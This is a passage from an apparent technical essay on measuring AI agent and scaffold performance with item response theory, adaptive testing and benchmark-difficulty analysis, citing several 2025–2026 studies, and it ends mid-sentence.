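The additive model came close to the best that one-parameter IRT could do. But the simple baseline ignored both the tested model and the scaffold, so much of the improvement over it may have come from including the tested model's identity. A fairer test of the scaffold term would compare the additive model with a predictor that uses the identity of the tested model but ignores the scaffold.

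The additive model's error in predicting a pairing's ability, also given in the paper, is more informative about scaffolds. It averaged 0.79 units for 30 unseen pairings on SWE-bench Verified. On a task where the true chance of success is 50%, an error of that size would mean predicting 69% or 31%. The additive model predicts well which tasks an agent will solve, mostly because some tasks are much harder than others, but it is too imprecise to estimate what a scaffold would add to a new model.

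Ge and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the model's and scaffold's abilities. Adding them gave an AUC of 0.939 on hidden results from SWE-bench Verified. Using only the larger gave 0.937, as did using only the smaller. If only the smaller ability counts, a better scaffold doesn't help a model that is weaker than its scaffold, whereas if only the larger counts, it doesn't help a model that is stronger than its scaffold. AUC barely distinguishes between these rules, so it is weak evidence for addition.

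The data also provide few tests of the additive model. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once. The program can give such a scaffold whatever ability fits its single pairing, so that pairing can't show whether additivity holds. SWE-bench Pro and GSO can't show this either, because every model used the same scaffold. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the average model appears with about three scaffolds. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may fail as companies train more models alongside their own scaffolds.

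The fitted values still give a realistic version of the worked example. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33. The scaffold values are −0.46 for mini-SWE-agent and 0.55 for OpenHands CodeAct 2.1, a difference of about one unit. Excluding tasks that no agent solved, the average difficulty is −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO. On a task of average difficulty, switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands should raise the model's chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points on Verified, 5 on Pro and 23 on GSO.

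Direct comparisons suggest that the true shift is smaller. In the public results that Hu and colleagues collected, OpenHands raised the log-odds of the total score by 0.57 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.25 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The versions of OpenHands may differ, and the change in the log-odds of a total score somewhat understates the shift on each task, but neither seems likely to explain the whole difference between 0.25 and 1. A leaderboard ranking of scaffolds is useful for choosing which ones to try, but it can't replace a controlled comparison.

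### Predicting difficulty before running anything

A team that wants harder tasks would like to know how hard a candidate is before paying for runs. An average run of one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. Ge and colleagues therefore trained a predictor of difficulty:

1. They fitted an IRT model to tasks that many agents had attempted, which gave each task a difficulty.
2. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task on fixed scales, such as how much specialized knowledge it needs and how complex the reference solution is. An agent running GPT-5.4 explored the code and rated features such as its size. They used 15 ratings per task.
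3. They also had an open-weight language model turn the task and its solution into a list of numbers, known as an embedding.
4. They fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from these ratings and numbers.

They then hid some tasks, predicted their difficulty, and combined it with each agent's known ability to predict success. The table gives the AUC.

| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | With predicted difficulty | With difficulty fitted to actual results |
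|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The predictions closed between 30% and 54% of the gap between knowing nothing about a task's difficulty and having real results for it. When the researchers hid an entire benchmark, the ratings alone gave an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, well below the 0.91 reached with real results. Adding the reference solution helped most on GSO, raising the AUC from 0.728 to 0.774. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the task description alone did almost as well as all the information combined.

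A team could use such a predictor to discard candidate tasks that are obviously too easy. Because it was trained on results from agents on public leaderboards, it would not show whether a task is hard for the particular reason the team's skill file addresses.

### When a scaffold helps only some tasks

The additive model assumes that a scaffold shifts the log-odds of success equally on every task, but a skill file for PDF forms does not. Suppose a model solves half of 100 equally hard tasks, and the file adds two units of log-odds on the 20 tasks that need its content and nothing on the other 80. The success rate on the 20 rises from 50% to 88%, and the overall rate rises from 50% to 57.6%. Fitting the additive model would give a shift of 0.31 on every task, which is far too low for the 20 and too high for the 80.

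In psychometrics, a test question shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. On a school exam, this usually suggests that the question is unfair. In a test of a skill file, the two groups are runs with and without the file, and the difference on relevant tasks is the benefit the team wants to measure.

The simplest way to include it is to label the tasks and estimate two effects:

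log-odds(success) = θ(model) − β(task) + w·F + v·F·N

F is 1 for runs with the file and 0 for runs without it. N is 1 for relevant tasks, which need the file's content, and 0 for the rest. The file's effect is w on unrelated tasks and w + v on relevant ones. A negative w would suggest that the file interferes with unrelated tasks. The team has to label the tasks before it sees any results, because otherwise it could label every improved task relevant and create the effect it was looking for.

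Estimating a separate effect for each task is much harder. With ten runs with the scaffold and ten without, and success rates near 50%, the standard error for one task's effect is about 0.9. For the average effect across twenty relevant tasks, with five runs per task in each condition, it is about 0.3. The program also can't estimate both an overall effect and an unrestricted effect for every task, because raising the overall effect and lowering every task effect by the same amount gives the same fit. Evaluators can resolve this by assuming that certain tasks are unaffected, or by treating the task effects as random deviations that average zero.

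Hardy and colleagues took the second approach. Their model for each benchmark adds three interactions to the basic terms:

log-odds = constant + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

The task-by-scaffold term allows a scaffold to help on some tasks and hurt on others. Researchers fitted statistical models of this kind to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covered 13 scaffolds and 54 AI models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Pooling all nine benchmarks, they estimated an 84% probability that task-specific differences were larger between scaffolds than between AI models. They interpret this as a sign that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

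Their data could not show whether a scaffold helps a particular model on a particular task. Most combinations of task, model and scaffold had only one run, and such an effect can't be distinguished from chance without repeated runs of the same combination.

The same gap weakens a result in *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that writes and revises scaffolds automatically. To argue that human-designed scaffolds don't get the full performance out of a model, the paper compares five open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved by at least one of the five and only 52 by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that different scaffolds lead the same model to solve different issues, and that the best scaffold missed 37 issues that at least one other solved.

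Chance could produce most of this pattern. A single scaffold could produce similar totals if it always solved 48 issues, solved another 141 half the time, and never solved the rest. In five runs it would solve about 184 issues at least once and about 52 every time, as the five scaffolds did. It would average about 118 per run, close to the 102 to 119 that the four weaker scaffolds solved. The best scaffold solved 147, which is far outside the normal variation in this example, so it probably was better overall. The example assumes a lot of randomness, and some of the differences between the scaffolds are probably real, but we can't tell how many from the overlap between single runs.

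### When a scaffold suits some models better than others

Additivity also fails if a scaffold helps one model more than another. Starace found such an interaction on GAIA under each method used to handle the lost attempts. *MedicalHarness* measured the size of such an interaction in a more balanced experiment, which ran each of five models in each of five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, and their interaction for another 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs.

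The interaction between harness and model appeared to matter as much as the harness itself, but roughly half of its 12% share may be spurious. With this design, random variation between runs would by itself produce an interaction share of about 6%. Floor and ceiling effects can also create an apparent interaction, because the shares are based on plain scores.

Some of the differences are too large for that explanation. On browser tasks, replacing the OpenClaw harness with Claude Code raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 3% to 26%, a shift of about 2.4 in log-odds. The same change raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 46% to 47%, a shift of 0.04.

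Leaving out the interaction can produce a misleading conclusion. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models with two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, using a test framework called Corral. One scaffold was ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as ordinary text. The other was structured tool calling, in which the model provider's interface extracts the calls. In their statistical model of success, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance and the models' reasoning ability for 41.4%. They conclude that the scaffold contributes little.

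The scores for complete tasks give a different impression. The table averages them over 17 equally weighted combinations of domain and difficulty level.

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% | −2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% | +28 |

GPT-OSS-120B solved none of the tasks on building surfaces for catalysis with ReAct and all of them with structured tool calling. Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight statistical models. Two let the scaffold's effect vary by domain or difficulty level, but none let it vary by AI model. Their preferred statistical model estimates a single scaffold effect for all three AI models, which averages a large gain with two small losses. The 1.5% is therefore not evidence that the scaffold matters little for any given AI model, and two simple scaffolds are too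 few to support a general claim about scaffolds.

Adding a model-by-scaffold term fixes the formula, but estimating it takes several models. Hardy and colleagues give a formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models when scaffolds vary. Exchanging the roles of models and scaffolds gives the uncertainty in a scaffold's average effect:

error variance = σ²(task × scaffold) / n(tasks) + σ²(model × scaffold) / n(models) + σ²(rest) / (n(tasks) × n(models))

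Adding tasks shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. If a skill file's effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.5, a test with one model leaves an uncertainty of at least 0.5 about the file's average effect, however many tasks it includes. Hardy and colleagues found the equivalent limit when ranking models. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, unlimited similar tasks would have raised the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1.

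If the team plans to use its skill file with only one model, it can ignore the middle term. It then needs to measure the file's effect on that model, and more tasks and repeated runs are a good use of its money.

### Who takes the calibration test

Estimating difficulty requires results from many models, and they are often in short supply. If the abilities are known, the standard error of a task's difficulty in the one-parameter model is about

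1 / √(N × p(1 − p))

where N is the number of test-takers and p is their chance of success. (The quantity p(1 − p) is the Fisher information from one answer.) With 12 test-takers and p near 50%, the standard error is 0.58. If p is 90%, it rises to 0.96, enough to confuse an easy task with one of moderate difficulty. With 100 test-takers and p near 50%, it falls to 0.2.

Takayama and Shimizu explain that querying the same model repeatedly may reduce the noise in its results but doesn't add independent respondents. Ten runs of one model show how hard a task is for that model, and the task may be much easier for another. For multiple-choice questions, they get more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the correct answer instead of only whether its answer was right. Agent tasks rarely provide this probability, because the model reasons and acts before it answers.

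Discrimination is particularly hard to estimate from a small sample of test-takers. Ríos-García and colleagues wrote diagnostic questions for all eight domains and fitted separate two-parameter models to the factual-knowledge and reasoning questions, with only three AI models as test-takers. They therefore had just three right-or-wrong answers from which to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, so those estimates must depend mostly on the priors. Their ability estimates, one for each AI model in each domain, are more reliable because each uses answers to 20 to 106 questions. With a dozen test-takers, the one-parameter model is the safer choice.

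Related models provide less evidence about task difficulty than the same number of unrelated models. Two versions of a model from one company may share training data and make the same mistakes, and results from one model in five harnesses are even less independent. The usual standard errors assume independence, so they will be too small. A team can check how much this matters by leaving out one model family at a time and seeing whether the estimated difficulties change.

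One number may also be too few to describe a model's ability. In the diagnostic tests of factual knowledge by Ríos-García and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 0.88 on questions about atomic force microscopy, but on inorganic analysis GPT-4o scored 0.25 and Claude scored 0.70. No single difference in ability fits both results well. A scaffold can make this problem worse by improving only one of the abilities a test requires. For example, a search tool might improve factual knowledge but not arithmetic. IRT models can include several abilities, but they then need even more data. A small team will usually do better to group tasks by the kind of work they require and estimate the scaffold's effect in each group.

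A shared ability can still be useful for broad comparisons. Hardy and colleagues split each model's performance into a part shared across all nine benchmarks and a part specific to some of them. The shared part had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with the rankings on four other benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of scores. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

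Difficulty also depends on the scaffolds the test-takers used. A question about last week's news is nearly impossible for models without a search tool and easy for models with one. If every test-taker ran without search, IRT would give the question a high difficulty, and the results would not show that this depends on the missing tool. The difficulties that Ge and colleagues report for SWE-bench Pro and GSO have this limitation, since each benchmark used only one scaffold. If that scaffold suits a benchmark badly, all its tasks will look harder than they are for agents with other scaffolds.

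Details of the test procedure can change the results. Takayama and Shimizu combined results for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, from two public leaderboards that used different procedures, and found that estimated ability shifted systematically between them. Task difficulties estimated from old leaderboard results may therefore be misleading for a team that uses another harness or prompt.

The team with the skill file should calibrate its tasks in the harness it intends to use, with several unrelated models and without the file. If it includes runs with the file and ignores how the file's effect varies by task, the tasks that the file helps most will look easier than they are without it. With a separate calibration, the team can predict how the model will do on each task at its current ability, then see where runs with the file do better or worse than predicted.

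## Choosing the most informative tasks adaptively

A team that knows how hard its tasks are can skip those the model nearly always solves and spend its budget on tasks near the model's limit. An adaptive test does this by using the results so far to pick each new task.

### Fisher information

In the two-parameter model, the Fisher information from one attempt at a task is

I = a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of success and a is the task's discrimination. Information from independent attempts adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about

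SE = 1 / √(total information)

With a discrimination of 1, a task that the model solves half the time provides 0.25 units of information. A task that it solves 96% of the time provides 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.038, so a team needs about 6.5 times as many of these easier tasks to get the same precision.

| Chance of success | Information per task | Tasks needed to match 100 tasks solved half the time |
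|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 119 |
| 85% | 0.128 | 196 |
| 96% | 0.038 | 651 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2,525 |

High discrimination makes a task more informative only when the model's ability is near the task's difficulty. If a task is one unit easier than the model's ability, raising the discrimination *a* from 1 to 2 increases the information from 0.20 to 0.42. If the task is three units easier, the same change cuts the information from 0.045 to 0.010, because the model almost never fails.

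### An adaptive test, step by step

The method comes from educational testing and needs a task bank, a collection of tasks with known difficulties.

1. The program gives the agent a provisional ability, often 0, the middle of the scale.
2. It computes the information that each unused task would carry at that ability and picks the highest. If all tasks discriminate equally, this is the task whose difficulty is closest to the provisional ability.
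3. The agent attempts the task, and the program updates the ability using all the results so far.
4. The program stops if the standard error has reached a target or the budget has run out. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Suppose all discriminations are 1, and the program starts from a normal prior on ability with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent passes a task of difficulty 0, and its ability estimate rises to 0.40. It passes a task of difficulty 0.40, and the estimate rises to 0.74. It then fails a task of difficulty 0.74, and the estimate falls to 0.45. The steps get smaller as results accumulate.

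Adaptive tests differ in how they select questions. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, started each test with a random question. ATLAS, the program in Li, Tang and colleagues' *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), picks at random from the five most informative questions so that the test does not rely too heavily on one type. It stops when it reaches a chosen standard error, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500.

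The number of tasks needed depends largely on the target standard error. With discriminations of 1, even n perfectly matched tasks give a standard error no lower than 2/√n, so reaching 0.3 takes at least 45 tasks, 0.2 at least 100, and 0.1 at least 400.

### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested the method on models still in training. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each question in six public benchmarks, including MMLU and the commonsense test HellaSwag. They then evaluated six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training.

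They compared three methods. The first scores accuracy on random questions, the second estimates ability from random questions, and the third, Fluid Benchmarking, estimates ability from questions it selects adaptively. With 100 questions per benchmark, the averages were:

| Measure | Random questions, accuracy | Random questions, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
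| Fluctuation between successive points in training (lower is better) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Rank correlation between training progress and measured performance (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Estimating ability instead of accuracy produced most of the improvement in predicting ranks, while choosing questions adaptively produced most of the reduction in noise. With 500 questions, the advantage of adaptive choice in predicting ranks almost disappeared (8.3 against 8.4 for ability estimated from random questions), but the noise was still less than half as large.

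Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

In the result most relevant to a saturated test, OLMo2-7B's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no consistent improvement over the last 30% of training. Its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising over the same period. Adaptive selection worked because HellaSwag still contained questions that were hard for this fairly small model. It would help much less with a model that solves nearly all the available questions.

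In a separate demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighboring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed test length would have been wasteful at some points and imprecise at others.

ATLAS improved on random sampling less than its best figures suggest. On HellaSwag, it estimated ability with an error of 0.157 using an average of 41 questions, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. But when Li and colleagues converted the estimates back into percentages correct, ATLAS was only about as accurate as 100 random questions, though it used fewer. Its errors were 4.8 points against 4.9 on WinoGrande, and 2.3 against 2.1 on TruthfulQA.

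### When one task costs dollars

Savings matter more for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one attempt at a task in a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified costs a median of $3.26, ranging from $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and scaffold.

Ge and colleagues simulated adaptive tests of 30 combinations of model and scaffold on the full SWE-bench Verified, starting each test from the ability their additive model predicted. This starting estimate was as good as one from about ten random tasks. By roughly 40 tasks, random and adaptive selection gave similar errors. Running 40 of the 500 tasks costs about $28 to $40, and most of the saving comes from running fewer tasks, not from selecting them adaptively. Forty tasks are enough to place an agent roughly but too few to detect a modest gain from a scaffold, since even 40 perfectly matched tasks each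 with and without the scaffold leave a standard error of about 0.45 on the difference.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports the largest test on a working product, a data analysis agent at Meta whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours to run. She and Lin calibrated the questions on 287 past runs, then used 287 later runs to check how well a subset of the questions predicted the full score. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

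| Questions run | Random | Fixed set spread over difficulty | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With 50 questions, the adaptive test did worse than random selection. It picks questions near the agent's limit, which do not represent the whole benchmark, and has to reconstruct the full score from the statistical model. A version that allowed for several abilities did better, with errors of 2.0 points at 100 questions and 1.0 at 200.

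She and Lin still chose the fixed sets for everyday use. To build one, they sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups, and took the middle question from each. The agent can attempt all the questions in a fixed set in parallel, whereas an adaptive test needs each result to choose the next question. A fixed set also shows which questions changed between two versions of the agent. The sets worked without recalibration on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.5 points at 200 questions.

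An error of 1.4 points is small for monitoring but larger than the one-point gain in the running example. If the errors of two runs were independent, the estimated difference between their scores would be off by about two points on average. Using the same questions in both runs should cancel part of this error, but the study did not measure how much, or how often a partial test would miss a real change.

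### Simple filters and their limits

Ndzomga proposes running only the tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, a rule that needs no sequential program. Every task in that range provides at least 84% of the maximum information for an agent whose chance of success matches the past average. On seven benchmarks, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Its average rank correlation with the full results was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for random tasks. Using the hardest tasks did worst, at 0.64, because a task that every agent fails can't help rank them.

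The rule preserves rankings better than scores, which is a limitation for a team that wants to know the size of a gain. When Ndzomga predicted results for scaffolds that had not been used to choose the tasks, the best methods kept a rank correlation of 0.92 but explained only 65% of the variation in scores.

The past pass rate can also mislead a team with a strong model. If the past agents all had an ability of 0 and the team's model has an ability of 3.2, the model will solve between 91% and 98% of the tasks in the 30% to 70% band. The team needs tasks that its own model solves about half the time, and past agents would almost always have failed those. On the SciCode benchmark, only four of the 65 tasks fell in the band even for the average agent.

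Teams without past results can ask a language model to judge which tasks look difficult. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), this method found more failures than random selection. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 in the SWE-agent harness failed 91.7% of the tasks the judge selected and 64.5% of a random selection of the same size. But the judge's selection would have been worse than the random one for measuring a gain. If all the tasks in each set were equally hard, a task with the judge's 8.3% success rate would provide about a third as much information as one with the random set's 35.5%. The method suits a nearly saturated test better. If a judge could raise a model's failure rate from 4% to 20% by selecting harder tasks, each task would provide about four times as much information.

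### Tasks for measuring a difference

An evaluator of a scaffold wants to know the difference between two abilities, and a good task has to be informative about both. If the difficulties are known and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about

SE = √(1 / information without + 1 / information with)

The table shows the result for a scaffold worth one unit of log-odds, with 100 equally hard tasks that each arm attempts once.

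| Success without the scaffold | Success with it | Standard error | True effect divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 62% | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 92% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 96% | 98.5% | 0.97 | 1.0 |

The team therefore needs about 11 times as many tasks at a baseline of 96% as at 38%, rather than 6.5 times as many, because the scaffold moves the model's ability even further from the tasks' difficulty.

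A team should choose tasks whose difficulty is halfway between the ability it expects without the scaffold and the ability it expects with it. With a discrimination of 1, the reciprocal of the information from one attempt is 2 + 2 cosh(θ − β), and the sum of this quantity over the two abilities is smallest when β is halfway between them. For gains of 0.5 to 2 units, the model alone solves such tasks about 44% to 27% of the time.

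The choice of difficulty matters less when the expected gain is small. Choosing tasks at the baseline ability instead of the midpoint requires only 7% more tasks for a gain of one unit, but almost twice as many for a gain of three. If the team has little idea how large the gain will be, it can spread the tasks between the baseline and the highest ability it considers plausible. It should take the task difficulties from earlier runs, because picking the tasks that the baseline happens to fail in the comparison itself would exaggerate the gain.

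### The same tasks or separate paths

A team could run two ordinary adaptive tests, one with the scaffold and one without, and subtract the estimated abilities. Each arm would get tasks matched to its own ability. If the additive model were exact, this approach would need 6% fewer tasks for a gain of one unit and 40% fewer for a gain of three.

The saving comes with a risk, because errors in the calibrated difficulties can bias the comparison. Suppose the harder tasks are half a unit easier than their calibration indicates. If only the arm with the scaffold reaches those tasks, its ability will look half a unit too high, and the team will credit the scaffold with the difference. If both arms attempt the same tasks, the error raises both estimates equally and cancels. Hardy and colleagues point out that, in general, the effect of task difficulty cancels from a comparison only when both sides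 face the same tasks with the same weights.

Separate paths are most misleading when a scaffold helps only on some tasks. For example, a model with an ability of 0 might be tested on tasks drawn from a bank of 200. Half of the tasks don't involve PDF forms and have a difficulty of 0, while the other half do and have a difficulty of 2. The skill file adds two units of ability on the form tasks and nothing on the rest.

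Whether the adaptive test detects the file's benefit depends on luck in the first few tasks. Without the file, the test begins with tasks of difficulty 0, the model solves half of them, and the test stays at that difficulty. The same thing usually happens with the file, because it doesn't help on these tasks. The provisional ability stays near 0, so the program doesn't offer a form task. Both arms end with similar ability estimates and reasonably small standard errors, and the team concludes that the file does nothing. But if the model with the file happens to solve its first four tasks, its provisional ability passes 1 and the program offers a form task. If the model does well on several form tasks, the program keeps offering them, and the final ability estimate may be near 2.

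Suppose instead that both arms attempt the same 50 tasks of each kind. Success on the form tasks rises from an expected 12% to 50%, while success on the others stays at 50%. The team can see that the file works and on which kind of task.

Both arms should therefore attempt the same tasks, with the shares of relevant and unrelated tasks fixed in advance. Li and colleagues warn that a shortened test without rules for content may overemphasize narrow skills. Within each group, the team can still choose tasks adaptively. After each pair of runs, it updates both ability estimates and picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to their midpoint. It should stop when the standard error of the difference reaches a target set beforehand, not when the gain first becomes statistically significant, because checking for significance after every task makes a false positive more likely.

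Most teams can use a fixed list of tasks instead. If a pilot run estimates the midpoint to within half a unit, the tasks lose only about 6 to 11% of their information for a gain of one unit. An adaptive program can recover little more than that, and the team could no longer run everything in parallel.

### Repeated answers as a guide to the right tasks

A task's average pass rate across agents doesn't show whether the task is near the limit of any one agent's ability. If half of all past agents always solve a task and the other half never do, the average is 50%, but the task is not near any agent's limit. Running each agent on the task several times reveals such cases.

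Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, built a selection method called BSDProbe on this idea. They collected 20 answers to each question from each of six Qwen3 models, ordered from weakest to strongest on the benchmark. For each question they traced how the share of correct answers changed along this order and fitted a curve that never falls. The resulting profile records:

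- where along the order half of the improvement has occurred
- how wide a range of models the middle half of the improvement covers
- how well the answers support the improvement, based on its size, the evidence that the strongest model beats the weakest, and how consistent the stronger models' answers are
- whether stronger models do worse often enough to suggest a faulty question

BSDProbe chooses a subset by removing questions with suspicious reversals, sampling across the range of positions, and favoring narrow, well-supported improvements. A comparison on six benchmarks measured how far apart models scored on 100-question subsets, relative to the full benchmark. BSDProbe beat the best rival method on each benchmark by an average of 17.9%.

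That figure comes from using the same six models to choose the questions and to test them, which favors the method. When the researchers chose questions with other models, the subsets still separated the Qwen3 models more widely than the full benchmarks did. But on the mathematics benchmark MATH, agreement with the full ranking fell from 1.00 (the same order) to between 0.72 and 0.75. A team should therefore calibrate with models similar to the one it plans to test.

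The full procedure takes 120 answers per question, or about $390 per task at the median agent cost of $3.26 per run. A team with one model can use a cheaper version. For the model with ten uncertain tasks in the running example, running all 100 tasks five times would give mixed results on about nine of the ten. The team could then rerun only the tasks with mixed results, repeatedly and in both arms.

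If the team found all ten and ran each ten times per arm, it would use 100 runs per arm, the same as one pass over the full test. For a file worth one unit on those tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.32, compared with 0.94 in the earlier example with one run each. The result would apply only to those ten tasks, and the team would need new tasks to find out whether the file helps equally on others.

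### What the task bank cannot provide

Adaptive selection can only choose from the tasks in the bank, so its precision is limited when even the hardest tasks are easy for the agent. Suppose an agent's ability is three units above the hardest tasks available. It solves those tasks 95% of the time, and each provides 0.045 units of information. If the bank has 100 tasks at that difficulty, running them all gives a standard error of about 0.47, against 0.20 for 100 tasks matched to the agent's ability. Reaching 0.20 with tasks at the top difficulty would take about 550 of them. If most of the bank is easier still, running 100 tasks gives an even larger standard error.

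For a scaffold worth one unit, the standard error of the difference would be 0.89, so the true effect would be barely larger than its standard error. A precision target does not help either, because reaching a standard error of 0.3 for a single ability takes about 246 tasks like these, and a bank of 100 would run out first. If the program keeps choosing the hardest tasks left and the standard error barely falls, the bank is too easy for the agent.

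A bank can also seem to contain hard tasks without having useful difficulty estimates for them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model solved all get essentially the same maximum difficulty, although some may be much harder than others. A new model that outperforms all the calibration models will quickly reach these questions, and the program can then no longer use difficulty to choose the next one. Using repeated answers has the same limitation, since BSDProbe can't locate an improvement that would begin only with a model stronger than the six it uses.

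Calibrations also become less accurate as newer models are released. When Li and colleagues calibrated questions from the science test ARC on models released before May 2024 and then tested later models, the error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Results from newer models can correct the difficulty estimates for existing tasks, but if the agent already solves nearly all of those tasks, the bank needs harder ones.

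## Writing harder tasks and joining them to the old scale

A hard new task is useless for measuring what the skill file adds if the model fails it even with the file, or if it is hard for a reason the file doesn't address. The team also needs to know how the new tasks compare in difficulty with the old ones. Otherwise it can't tell whether a larger gain on the new test comes from a better skill file or from a test that leaves more room for scores to rise.

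### Where new tasks are needed

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark as a set of points on a line from the easiest task, at 0, to the hardest, at 1. They compare two models, but the same mathematics applies to one model with and without a scaffold. If Δ(z) is the gain on tasks of difficulty z, the gain on a test of n tasks is an average:

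gain = [Δ(z₁) + Δ(z₂) + … + Δ(zₙ)] / n

Two tests can show different gains for the same scaffold if their tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the gain rises linearly from zero on the easiest tasks, at difficulty 0, to 40 points on the hardest, at difficulty 1. A test with four tasks at difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would show an average gain of 10 points, while a test with tasks spread evenly across the scale would show 20.

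To measure how far a test is from a desired spread, Sun and colleagues sort the tasks by difficulty, pair them with target positions u, and average the distances. They call the result the difficulty distribution mismatch, or DDM:

DDM = [|z₁ − u₁| + … + |zₙ − uₙ|] / n

For four tasks, the targets in an even spread are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the DDM in the example is 0.25. If the gain changes by at most L points per unit of difficulty, the gain on the test differs from the gain on the target spread by at most L × DDM. Here that limit is 40 × 0.25, or 10 points, which equals the difference between the two tests. Sun and colleagues use an even spread as the default target when nobody knows where gains will occur. A team that knows how difficulty is spread across its own work should use that spread instead.

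Gaps in difficulty between tasks cause a different problem. Suppose a scaffold helps only on tasks with difficulties between 0.5 and 0.6, and the test has none there. Every task then has the same chance of success with and without the scaffold, so repeating the runs cannot reveal the improvement. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement covers a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, in the worst case no statistical test detects it more often than it raises a false alarm. Any wider range must contain at least one task, so enough repetitions will show the improvement.

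In the worst case, the scaffold helps only on tasks whose difficulty falls within the gap. A scaffold that shifts the log-odds of success equally on every task would also change results on the neighboring tasks, so we could detect the improvement with enough runs. Such a sharp limit is more plausible for a scaffold that helps with one kind of work. A test can have tasks at every difficulty and still miss that improvement if none of them need the skill file.

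Sun and colleagues estimated task difficulties for 25 benchmarks. They used 12 models of widely varying ability for most of them and public leaderboard results for four agent benchmarks. Ten benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The last column below gives the calculated largest gap to expect if the same number of tasks fell at random along the difficulty scale.

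| Benchmark | Tasks | Mismatch | Largest gap | Largest gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.01 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.09 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.10 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.14 |

The gaps in CORE-Bench Hard and AIME 2026 are about what tests of their size would have by chance. HumanEval's gap is nearly five times as large, so its tasks do cluster.

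These measures leave out the region that matters most for a saturated test. They set the hardest task in each benchmark at 1, so they can't show a gap above it, which is where a strong model needs new tasks. A team should extend the difficulty scale past that point. If its model has an ability of 3.2 in log-odds and the hardest old task has a difficulty of 1.7, the effect of a scaffold worth one unit would be easiest to detect on tasks with a difficulty of about 3.7, halfway between the model's ability without the scaffold (3.2) and with it (4.2).

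### Filling a gap automatically

Sun and colleagues also wrote a program, BenchFill, that rewrites existing tasks to fill gaps:

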